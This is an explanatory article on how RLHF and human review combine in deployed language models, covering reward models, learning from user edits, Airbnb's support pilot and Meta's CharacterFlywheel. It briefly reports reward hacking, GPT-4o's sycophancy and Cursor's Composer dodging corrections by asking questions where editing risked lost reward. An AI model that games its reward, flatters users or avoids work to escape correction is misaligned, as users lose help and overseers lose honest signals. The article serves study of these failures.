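# Human review and RLHF in deployed language models: how the two kinds of feedback are combined and where they fail

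## How people's judgments reach a deployed language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores. Human review begins after a company deploys the model. People read its output, before or after it takes effect, and approve it, correct it, reject it or escalate it to someone else. Companies that run language models commonly use both RLHF and human review. A reviewer's correction to a live answer can also become training data for the next version of the model.

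### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At that point it can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an act against internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that model further, names Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops. This further training is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

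The usual template is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, first had them write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, mainly gets the model to answer prompts.

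Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt in another set of 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert says this works so well because people (and models) find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is strictly relative, so an answer can be recorded as the better one even when both are wrong.

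From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way to connect such numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

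Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen answer. A reward model that puts the chosen answer ahead by 1 has a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it behind by 1 has a loss of 1.31. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose the answer over the sort of answers they saw beside it, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or even acceptable.

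The last step is reinforcement learning, for which Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors' judgments thus influence how the model answers prompts that no contractor saw. The gain was large for the time. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

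Left unchecked, this last step goes wrong in a predictable way. The reward model only approximates human judgment and was fitted to answers of a certain kind, so a strong enough optimizer will find answers that it scores wrongly. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare words repeated many times because an accident of training made them raise the score. Raising the score without delivering what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Lambert also describes an early experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

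The common remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from where it started. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{start}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model π's answer, and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the one trained on example answers. The constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. Suppose an answer scores 1.5 and is now 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.2. The larger β is, the closer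 the model stays to the starting model and the less it can change to raise its score.

Most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. It limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF training also made their models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Strengthening the penalty by raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two tests they tried. Mixing some ordinary next-word prediction back into the training worked better.

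### Several rewards at once

InstructGPT had one reward model. Commercial systems now often have several, and in its simplest form the combined reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1\, r_{\text{helpful}} + w_2\, r_{\text{safe}} + w_3\, r_{\text{user}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes training a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained it on answers from a product in use, each marked according to whether the user had reacted that way. They then trained a language model on the predicted reaction together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

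The weights matter as much as the scores. Suppose two answers each score 0.9 for safety. One is accurate and dry, scoring 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for predicted user reaction. The other is pleasant and slightly wrong, scoring 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for user reaction, the accurate answer wins by 0.76 to 0.70. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the pleasant answer wins by 0.72 to 0.62, although the individual scores are the same. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI describes its own training in similar terms. It uses supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning on signals from a variety of sources, and the relative weighting of those signals shapes the model's behavior. Someone at the company has to choose the weights, and preference data can't settle that choice, however much of it there is.

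By 2026 RLHF was one of several training stages. Developers also train models with rewards based on results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of different kinds of training. People's preferences remain important where no such check exists, as with tone, tact or the usefulness of advice. In a reply to an upset customer, for example, a program can check the refund terms but not the tone.

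### One wrong answer and where its correction can go

Human review usually starts from a particular case. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which a language model drafts replies for customer-support staff. When a customer writes in, one model searches a collection of help articles, internal policies and past cases, and another ranks the results. The language model receives the top results in its prompt and writes two replies. A support worker then says which reply is better and whether they would use it, gives reasons, marks whether the documents were relevant, and flags any missing knowledge.

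For example, a guest might ask such a system what happens if she cancels three days before arrival. The system drafts a reply offering a full refund, but the support worker notices that the terms of her booking allow only half.

The worker first corrects the sentence in the live reply and sends it, so the guest gets the right answer. If nothing else happens, the model may well draft the same mistake for the next guest.

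The article on cancellations may have been out of date, or the search may not have returned it. Then the correction belongs in the knowledge base, and it will improve every later draft that draws on the article. The company could also add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. Developers use it to supply facts such as the date and to patch the model's behavior.

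The corrected reply can become a training example for the model to imitate. The correction also makes a preference pair, with the worker's version preferred over the original draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit supplies both of these, along with a penalty measured by how much the person had to change. A preference pair can train a reward model, as in InstructGPT, or it can train the language model without a separate reward model, through methods such as direct preference optimization.

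People's judgments can also end up in test cases and in the company's written rules, two destinations that are easier to overlook. The company can store the guest's question with the correct terms and run it as a test on each new version before release. The test doesn't train the model, but it can stop a version that repeats the error from reaching customers. If the same mistake keeps turning up, the company may also revise its written rules for how the model should behave. It might require the assistant to look up the booking's own terms before promising a refund. That rule can then go into the system prompt, the instructions for the people who judge training answers, or a model grader, which is a language model that judges another model's answers, usually against written rules.

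| Where the correction goes | What changes | Does it change the language model's weights? | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reply | One customer's answer | No | Minutes to hours |
| Knowledge base or prompt | Later answers that use the article or instruction | No | Hours to days |
| Training example | The model's general habits | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Preference pair | The model's general habits, directly or through a reward model | Yes | Weeks to months |
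| Test case | Which versions the company releases | No | Until the next release |
| Revised rule | Instructions for people, graders and the model | Only if later training uses the rule | Days in a prompt, months in training |

The delays vary a great deal between companies. At Airbnb, an update took three months when staff labeled old conversations separately from their daily work. Collecting the labels during live support cut that to weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract for buying comparisons from an outside firm as weekly batches over about six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Those comparisons become less useful as training continues, since they work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model.

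Where a correction should go depends on why the draft was wrong, and the correction alone often does not show that. If the article gave the wrong terms, training the model to repeat the right ones would store in its weights a fact that the company may change next month. If the article was correct and the model did not use it, editing the article will not help, and training on a preference pair is more promising. Airbnb's labels help because they distinguish bad documents from bad writing. The company retrains its search and ranking models as well as the model that writes, so a judgment about a document's relevance can change weights elsewhere in the system without changing the writing model.

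A fault can also require several repairs. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* a return to the earlier version, changes to system prompts and training, and more guardrails. Many corrections, however, are stored but never used to change a model. Zhao and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove unreliable labels from the support workers, and it discarded 34.5% of the examples intended for the writing model.

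### Raters, reviewers and users

The people who supply these judgments stand in quite different positions, and much of the later argument turns on that.

A rater is someone paid to judge or rewrite model answers for training or evaluation. Raters usually see a prompt, some candidate answers and a set of instructions, and they have no use for the answer themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong and couldn't see the setting in which an answer would appear. For a time the contractors also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A rater looking at the refund draft would face the same problem,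 because without the booking's terms it reads as a clear and friendly reply. Raters do, however, have time for the task, training in a common standard and no personal interest in hearing a particular answer.

A reviewer checks a deployed model's output as part of a job or task that depends on it. The Airbnb support worker, for example, can open the booking, knows the house policies and has to deal with the guest if the reply is wrong. The 40 workers in Airbnb's trial each labeled about 11 cases a day on top of their ordinary duties. Their productivity held up, but Zhao and colleagues list fatigue over longer periods as a risk.

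Users have the most direct stake and know best what they were trying to do. They seldom fill in a form, but they leave user signals, which are traces of their reaction such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a continued conversation. Misra and colleagues argue that edits are likely to be of reasonable quality because the person making them needs the result. That is plausible for an email in one's own style, but it remains an assumption, and their experiments used simulated users. Users who need an answer may also be unable to check it. The guest asking about a refund has the most at stake but may not know the terms, and she would probably have given the wrong draft a thumbs-up.

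One person can have more than one of these roles. A programmer who corrects a model's code both uses the tool and reviews its output. Such differences aren't visible in the resulting data, because a preference pair has the same form whether it came from a contractor with a rulebook or a support worker with a customer waiting. A company that wants to treat these pairs differently has to record where each one came from.

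### Four views and five questions

People who build and study these systems disagree about which judgments to rely on most. Some favor the corrections that people make during everyday work, since those people know the case and need the answer to be right. Others prefer trained raters, who can apply a common standard with some care. A third group would rely on users' reactions, which come from the people the product is for and arrive in enormous numbers. A fourth wants the provider to write down its rules and have model graders apply them, while people check the graders and handle the hard cases. The choice depends largely on five factual questions. Do people agree enough for their judgments to be worth training on? Are the answers people approve of actually good? Do reviewers catch the mistakes in the answers they review? What does human feedback cost, and how much of a model's traffic can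 it cover? Can raters make a model follow someone else's rules by choosing between answers?

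## The case for training on corrections made during everyday work

Supporters of training on everyday corrections argue that feedback is better when the person giving it needs the answer to be right. A support worker who changes a refund from full to half before sending a reply has looked up the booking and will hear from the guest if the new figure is wrong. A rater who compares two drafts of the same reply has neither the booking record nor any contact with the guest. Supporters also argue that a company with a deployed model gets these corrections whether or not it plans to train on them, because people fix bad drafts as part of their work.

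Web search provides some good evidence for the first claim. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) describe how Microsoft's Bing judges whether a page suits a search. They treat the judgment of the person who ran the search as the gold standard and score everyone else against it. By that measure, Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the best crowd workers, who had training and close oversight, were 19% more accurate. Collecting more labels doesn't fix every error of this kind. For example, an assessor who doesn't realize that a searcher only wants to reach a particular site will mark that site down every time.

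The comparison depends on the searcher being right. That is almost true by definition when the question is what the searcher wanted. On a question of fact, such as the terms of a refund, the person also needs a way to check. Bing's most accurate labeler was GPT-4, at 28% above typical crowd workers, using a prompt the team chose because its labels agreed with searchers' own. This suggests that a small number of first-hand judgments can be useful as a standard for choosing a model grader, even if nobody trains on them directly.

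There is a separate argument for corrections over comparisons, which is that a correction contains something the model didn't write. If both of a model's answers are poor, choosing between them reveals little about what a good one looks like. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, show that the edited version need not be good either, as long as it is an improvement. They measure the quality of an edit by the share α of the possible improvement that it achieves:

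$$R(x,\bar y) - R(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(R(x,y^{*}) - R(x,y)\big)$$

Here *R* is an answer's value to the user, *y* is the draft, *ȳ* is the edited version and *y*\* is the best possible answer. If a draft is worth 2 out of 10, the best answer is worth 10 and a hurried worker leaves it at 4, then α is 0.25. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the model's answers fall short of the best ones on average, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/α. Edits that close a quarter of the gap therefore give a limit four times as high as perfect edits would. Edits that make drafts worse raise it further. On three benchmark tasks (film reviews, summaries and assistant dialogue), their method learned faster than conventional RLHF, even when the feedback was weak or noisy.

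Translators have produced this kind of data for years, since many of them earn their living by correcting machine output. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that it is hard to rank two plausible translations when one is more fluent and the other more faithful. An editor who sets out to improve a translation doesn't face that choice, and produces a preference pair in which the edited version is known to be the better one. Paid raters can rewrite answers too, but they lack the stake and the context that come with everyday work.

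### One edit, three training signals

Misra and colleagues give the fullest account of what a company can do with an edit. In the refund example, a worker in a hurry might change one word of the model's draft, from "You will receive a full refund" to "You will receive a partial refund". The new sentence is true, but the guest still doesn't know that the booking allows a half refund.

The simplest use of the edit is as an example to imitate. Write *x* for the guest's question and the documents supplied with it, *y* for the draft, *y′* for the edited reply and π for the model. Supervised fine-tuning on *n* edits minimizes

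$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose that after "You will receive a", the model gives "full" a probability of 0.6 and "partial", the corrected word, a probability of 0.1. The loss on "partial" is 2.30, and it drops to 1.20 if training raises the word's probability to 0.3. The calculation doesn't use the original draft, so training gives the model no information that anyone rejected "full".

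The second use keeps the draft and treats the edit as a preference pair, which Misra and colleagues feed to direct preference optimization (DPO). Let *g* be the change in the logarithm of a reply's probability since training began. The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y') - g(y)\,]\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and β times *g* serves as a reward score. At the start, *g* is zero for both replies, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the edit is 50%. Suppose training raises the probability of "partial" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of "full" from 0.6 to 0.4, and nothing else in the sentence changes. With β at 1, the predicted chance rises to 82%.

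The same formula can give a higher predicted chance even when training makes the model less likely to write the worker's version. If "partial" falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while "full" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the predicted chance rises to 75%, because the edit's probability has fallen by a smaller proportion than the draft's. The formula also doesn't control which words gain the probability that these two lose.

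The third use looks only at how much the worker had to change. The cost of a draft is its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn it into the edited reply, which Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft. One word out of six gives a cost of 0.17. A separate model *ĉ* learns to predict this cost from the question and the draft, and reinforcement learning then minimizes

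$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat c(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective from InstructGPT with a predicted cost in place of a predicted preference. Misra and colleagues use a cautious version in their mathematical analysis, assuming the highest cost consistent with the data wherever the prediction is uncertain. The cautious version is impractical to compute in general, and they didn't test any version of the objective.

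### When each signal works

If a hurried reviewer changes "full refund" to "partial refund", training the model to imitate the edit treats the new wording as the right answer and teaches the model to be vague. Training on the two versions as a preference pair teaches it only that "partial" is better than "full", which is correct and leaves room for a better answer.

Misra and colleagues assume that a user has at least some chance γ of producing the ideal reply in a single edit, whatever the draft. They prove that edited replies are then closer to the ideal than the drafts were, but that up to 1 − γ of the original distance can remain. That is at most a fifth of the distance if γ is 0.8, but as much as nine tenths if γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edits keeps this remaining error, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't remove it. Imitation therefore suits cases where users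 repair drafts thoroughly or the model was nearly right to begin with.

Preference training has no such floor in their analysis, but the drafts and edits must cover the range of answers the model might move toward, and the edits must, on balance, bring answers closer to what an ideal model would write. Stated exactly, the second assumption is that if the ideal model would write "half" four times as often as "full", users must change "full" to "half" four times as often as they change "half" to "full". That seems reasonable for a refund policy but less so for matters of taste, where one worker adds exclamation marks and another removes them.

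According to the theory, learning from edit distance works best when the distance is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good replies some of the time. Its weakness is that edit distance counts changed words regardless of their importance. A worker who adds "Hi Ana, thanks for getting in touch" to a correct six-word draft has inserted seven words, for an edit distance of 1.17, while correcting the wrong refund gave a distance of 0.17. Training on those two cases would penalize the missing greeting about seven times as heavily as the wrong refund. A draft that nobody edits has a distance of zero, even if nobody has read it carefully.

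A model can also avoid corrections by giving people nothing to correct. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from users, and part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes to their code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this behavior through monitoring and changed the reward. Without a fix, the share of requests in which Composer edited anything would have fallen steeply. Cursor's reward isn't Misra's edit distance, but a support model trained to avoid corrections could similarly learn to respond to every refund question with another question.

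### Combining the signals

Since the signals fail under different conditions, Misra and colleagues try two ways of using more than one. The first, early ensembling, adds the losses together before training, with a weight λ that someone has to choose:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{sup}}$$

The second, late ensembling, trains several models separately and lets the people using them decide. For each new request, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

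$$\text{average edit cost so far} \;-\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where *t* is the number of requests so far, *N* is how many of them this model has answered, and α (a different quantity from Tucker's) sets how adventurous the system is. The second term favors models with few trials, so the system keeps sampling each one until it has reason to stop.

They tested both on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played a user whose hidden preferences, such as "question answering style" or "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", varied with the kind of document. A thorough editor revised each draft to meet all the preferences, while a partial editor met only some each time, like the worker who wrote "partial refund". The training data came from one editor or the other, but the final test always used the thorough editor. The figures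 below are average edit costs over 200 test requests, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
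| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation reduced editing on summaries by over 40% with a thorough editor and by almost nothing with a partial one. Preference training was less sensitive to partial edits, but on summaries with a thorough editor it left the model worse than no training. The early ensemble was far better than either method on summaries, but much worse than preference training alone on emails with a partial editor. Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because its worst shortfall against the best method was the smallest, though only slightly, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the early ensemble.

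These results show that the choice of method matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence about feedback from people, because a language model with a fixed list of preferences doesn't get tired, misread the terms or approve a draft to clear a queue. Both DPO and the early ensemble produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the output before scoring it.

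Berger and colleagues used edits that people had actually made, 7,000 from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. They too found that combining the two methods worked best, with imitation first and preference training second. In the Russian test, the starting model scored 85.5 out of 100 on an automatic measure of translation quality. Preference training alone raised the score to 89.7, imitation alone to 95.3, and imitation followed by a combined loss to 95.9. The human edits scored 95.3.

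Their explanation is that preference training mostly reorders the answers a model might give. If the model is unlikely to write either the draft or the edit, it can learn to prefer the edit and still write something else. The starting model in the Russian test often translated its instructions instead of the text, so it first had to learn what a translation looked like. In German, where it was already competent, all the methods scored within 0.3 points of one another on the same measure. A support model that already writes reasonable replies is probably closer to the German case.

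### Knowledge the model lacked, and drafts it no longer writes

Corrections from real work have a problem that is easy to miss in simulated ones. Suppose a worker checks a guest's booking and changes the model's answer about canceling to "half." The correction is trustworthy because the worker could see the booking, but if the system never showed the booking to the model, the model can't learn to read it. It can instead learn to write "half" whenever a guest asks about canceling.

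Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) show in *Actionable Feedback* how common this is in medicine. Several of them work at Abridge, which sells software that drafts clinical notes from the audio of consultations for clinicians to edit. The team analyzed 30,000 encounters from more than 50 specialties and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague, for example. Such edits can be correct, but a model that imitates them learns to state things for which it has no evidence.

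Because real edits of this kind aren't public, Jeong and colleagues built a test from hospital records. Three small open models drafted discharge summaries for 5,821 admissions, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what the patient's clinician had written. Training on the raw edits made the models cover more of what clinicians include, but it also made them less faithful to the records. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 2.92 to 1.95.

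To fix this, GPT-5.5 compared every change in each edit with the patient's records and reversed the unsupported ones before training, so the model learned only from what it could have known. The model kept most of the gain in coverage and lost little accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions. They judged the untrained model more faithful than the one trained on raw edits in eight, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine. Ten admissions is a small sample, and for one of the three models, the filter's judgments about which changes had support matched the clinicians' only 78% of the time. Still, the drop in accuracy from raw edits was large and appeared in all three models on other measures too. This evidence suggests that a company takes a real risk if it trains on its reviewers' edits without checking what information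 the model had.

Corrections also become less useful when a company moves to a better model. Editors keep much of the old model's wording, so many of their corrections fix sentences the new model wouldn't write. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, measured this in Amazon's English-to-Hindi translation. Among 24,220 passages, 55% of the human edits were closer to the old system's output than to the new model's, and 24% were closer to the new model's. Training the new model to imitate the old edits raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and ordinary DPO lowered it by 0.4 points.

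Their own method gained 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 passages found a similar gain of 13.8. The method uses each old draft and its edited version mainly as examples of what to avoid. Training lowers the probability of both, the draft more than the edit, and penalizes the model if it becomes less likely to give its own original answer. A further constraint limits how far the model's choice of each word can drift. The team had selected the Hindi edits for improvements in style and fluency. The gains were in those areas, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the automatic check and 3.5 on the human one. For Turkish, where the team did not select edits this way, the overall gain was 4.6 points. Old corrections therefore keep some value, but the two standard ways of using them capture very little of it.

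### The Airbnb pilot

Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop, the best test of this view in a working business, deals with both difficulties more directly. Support workers report what knowledge a draft lacked, and Airbnb retrains the model on their judgments within weeks.

The pilot ran on a messaging channel for customers in the United States, where staff had hours to reply. Zhao and colleagues collected labels from 40 support workers on more than 5,000 cases. The workers labelled adoption, document relevance and missing knowledge, and rated each preferred draft as slightly better, better or significantly better than the other. A language model then compared these labels with the reply the worker had sent, and human experts checked a sample. The comparison could find, for example, that a worker had rejected a draft for its formatting and then sent a reply formatted the same way.

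Zhao and colleagues define agreement as the share of labels that pass this check. Agreement on preferences rose from 0.635 in the older offline process to 0.832 online. Agreement on whether the worker would use the draft rose from 0.721 to 0.775, and agreement on the relevance of documents rose from 0.436 to 0.923.

The numbers measure whether a label fits the reply, which is naturally easier for someone who is writing that reply, and not whether two workers would give the same label. The improvement in preferences also looks fragile. In a later experiment on about 2,000 cases with the same tool, Zhao and colleagues compared labels made before the worker answered the customer with labels made afterward. Agreement on preferences was about 67% either way, much nearer the offline figure than 0.832. Agreement on document relevance was about 95%, so that improvement held up. Timing mattered only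 for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% before the reply and 63.9% after it, apparently because workers quickly forget what they had to look up.

The company retrained its search, ranking and writing models on the live labels and compared them with models trained on the offline ones.

| Measure | Before | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
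| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Citation accuracy is the overlap between the documents the model cites and those a person cites. If the model cites two documents and the person cites three, with one in common, the score is one in four. Even the best result is low by that standard. Workers shown replies from the old and new systems preferred the new system's 60% of the time and the old system's 33%, and they adopted the new system's drafts 4.5% more often.

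Models trained on live labels did better on every measure, but offline labels alone produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness and about half the gain in finding documents. The test cases came from the live labels, which probably favored the models trained on those labels.

Much of the remaining advantage depended on cleaning the data. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the language model that filters out inconsistent labels, the share of relevant documents found fell to 0.670 and citation accuracy fell to 0.112, the same scores as the models trained offline. Helpfulness hardly changed. Collecting judgments during live work doesn't seem to be enough by itself, at least for finding and citing the right documents.

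### Preferred answers and adopted answers

One smaller test in the pilot combined the two kinds of feedback. On the same cases, Airbnb's workers compared two drafts, as an RLHF rater does, and decided whether to send one, as a reviewer does. Zhao and colleagues could therefore train the writing model on strong preferences alone ("better" or "significantly better") and then on only those strong preferences where the worker had also adopted the draft.

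| Training data for the writing model | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Strong preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Strong preferences, adopted drafts only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone increased helpfulness the most but made citations less accurate than before training. Keeping only adopted drafts raised citation accuracy above the baseline but eliminated two thirds of the gain in helpfulness.

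A likely reason is that a preference label only compares two drafts, while an adoption label records whether the worker used one. If both drafts falsely promise a full refund, a worker can sincerely mark the warmer one as significantly better and then send neither. Training on the preference label rewards the warmer draft, including its false promise, whereas filtering by adoption removes the pair. The helpfulness score probably adds to the contrast, since it comes partly from a model trained on human preferences and partly from GPT-4 with prompts describing what Airbnb considers helpful. Training on preferences should raise such a score whether or not the replies are better grounded.

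Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the three rows and no comparison with a random selection of preferences of the same size, so some of the effect could come from training on fewer examples. The drop of 0.014 in citation accuracy is also small. But the direction of the effect is what one would expect if preference and adoption measure different things, and the filter is easy to apply because a support tool can record which draft the worker sent without asking them.

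The rest of the labels took extra time. The median worker took 1.3 minutes to compare the drafts, about a minute to record the adoption decision, 1.9 minutes to rate the documents and 1.6 to identify missing knowledge. At the pilot's 11 cases a day, this adds up to roughly an hour, and the averages are much higher than the medians because some cases took far longer. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that people doing the job give good feedback than that they produce it without extra work. It also trained the writing model mainly on choices between the model's own drafts, so the three uses of an edit have yet to be tried on workers' edits in a business like this one.

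The pilot was short, covered one company and one language, and used a channel where nobody needed an answer within a minute. Another company's gain would depend heavily on the model it starts with. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.379 to 0.606 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose only from 0.632 to 0.644 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tried, and they describe the effect on helpfulness at that size as mixed. Qwen 2.5 32B started highest, at 0.672, and reached 0.683 with no change in its citations.

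## The case for trained raters as the main reward

Airbnb's support workers labeled whatever cases customers brought them, and the company's filter then threw out a third of the examples meant for the writing model. A company that hires raters has much more control over its data. It chooses the conversations, writes the guidelines and decides what to ask, and it can collect more judgments of one kind when the model has a particular fault. People who favor trained raters think this control matters more than whether the person judging has a personal stake in the answer. They would base most of the reward on raters' judgments and use signals from users as a supplement.

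*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* objects that raters aren't the users. Yet even when Meta's researchers trained a model on predicted Love reactions, they gave a weight of 0.7 to the helpfulness reward, which came from expert raters, and at most 0.3 to the reactions.

Meta spent several years refining what it asked of raters. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds. Raters saw answers from two different models, chose one and recorded how much better it was on a four-step scale. They could then improve the chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three answers, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected.

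Suppose a rater prefers a clear explanation of a refund policy to a curt one, then cuts two needless apologies from the clear one. The comparison alone would teach the reward model to prefer clear explanations to curt ones. The edit shows that even the better answer apologized too much. Meta also discarded pairs that raters considered nearly equal, and gave raters harder prompts as the models improved.

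### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Meta later applied this approach to a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are for entertainment and companionship, so there is seldom a correct reply for a program to check. The team's stated goal was to raise engagement. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B, the team produced 15 versions in a little over a year.

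A cycle begins with conversations that members of the public and internal testers (contractors, researchers and content specialists) have had with the current version. Software removes public conversations that fail privacy and safety checks and thins out near-duplicates. The team then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges and no single character supplies more than 3%.

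The privacy checks matter because strangers will read the data that remains. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports accounts from four contractors on Meta's AI projects, though not necessarily this one. They said they saw unredacted personal data more often than in similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling it.

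Raters see the character's description, the conversation so far and the replies they judge. They answer set questions, such as whether a reply refuses a harmless request or repeats a stock pattern. They also choose the more engaging of two replies and rewrite poor ones. Some raters work from finished conversations, while others chat with the character themselves.

Raters use separate sessions to test whether a character stays in role. They mildly challenge the character, tag any reply that breaks its instructions, and write a better one if both candidate replies fail. For example, if a user has created a gruff sea captain, a rater might ask it for help with homework and tag a reply that sounds like a cheerful assistant.

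The team trains two preference models on the rankings. One scores each reply separately, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The other takes two replies together and picks the better one. The team uses both to compare versions of the language model, in the hope that a version that has learned to fool one preference model will not fool the other.

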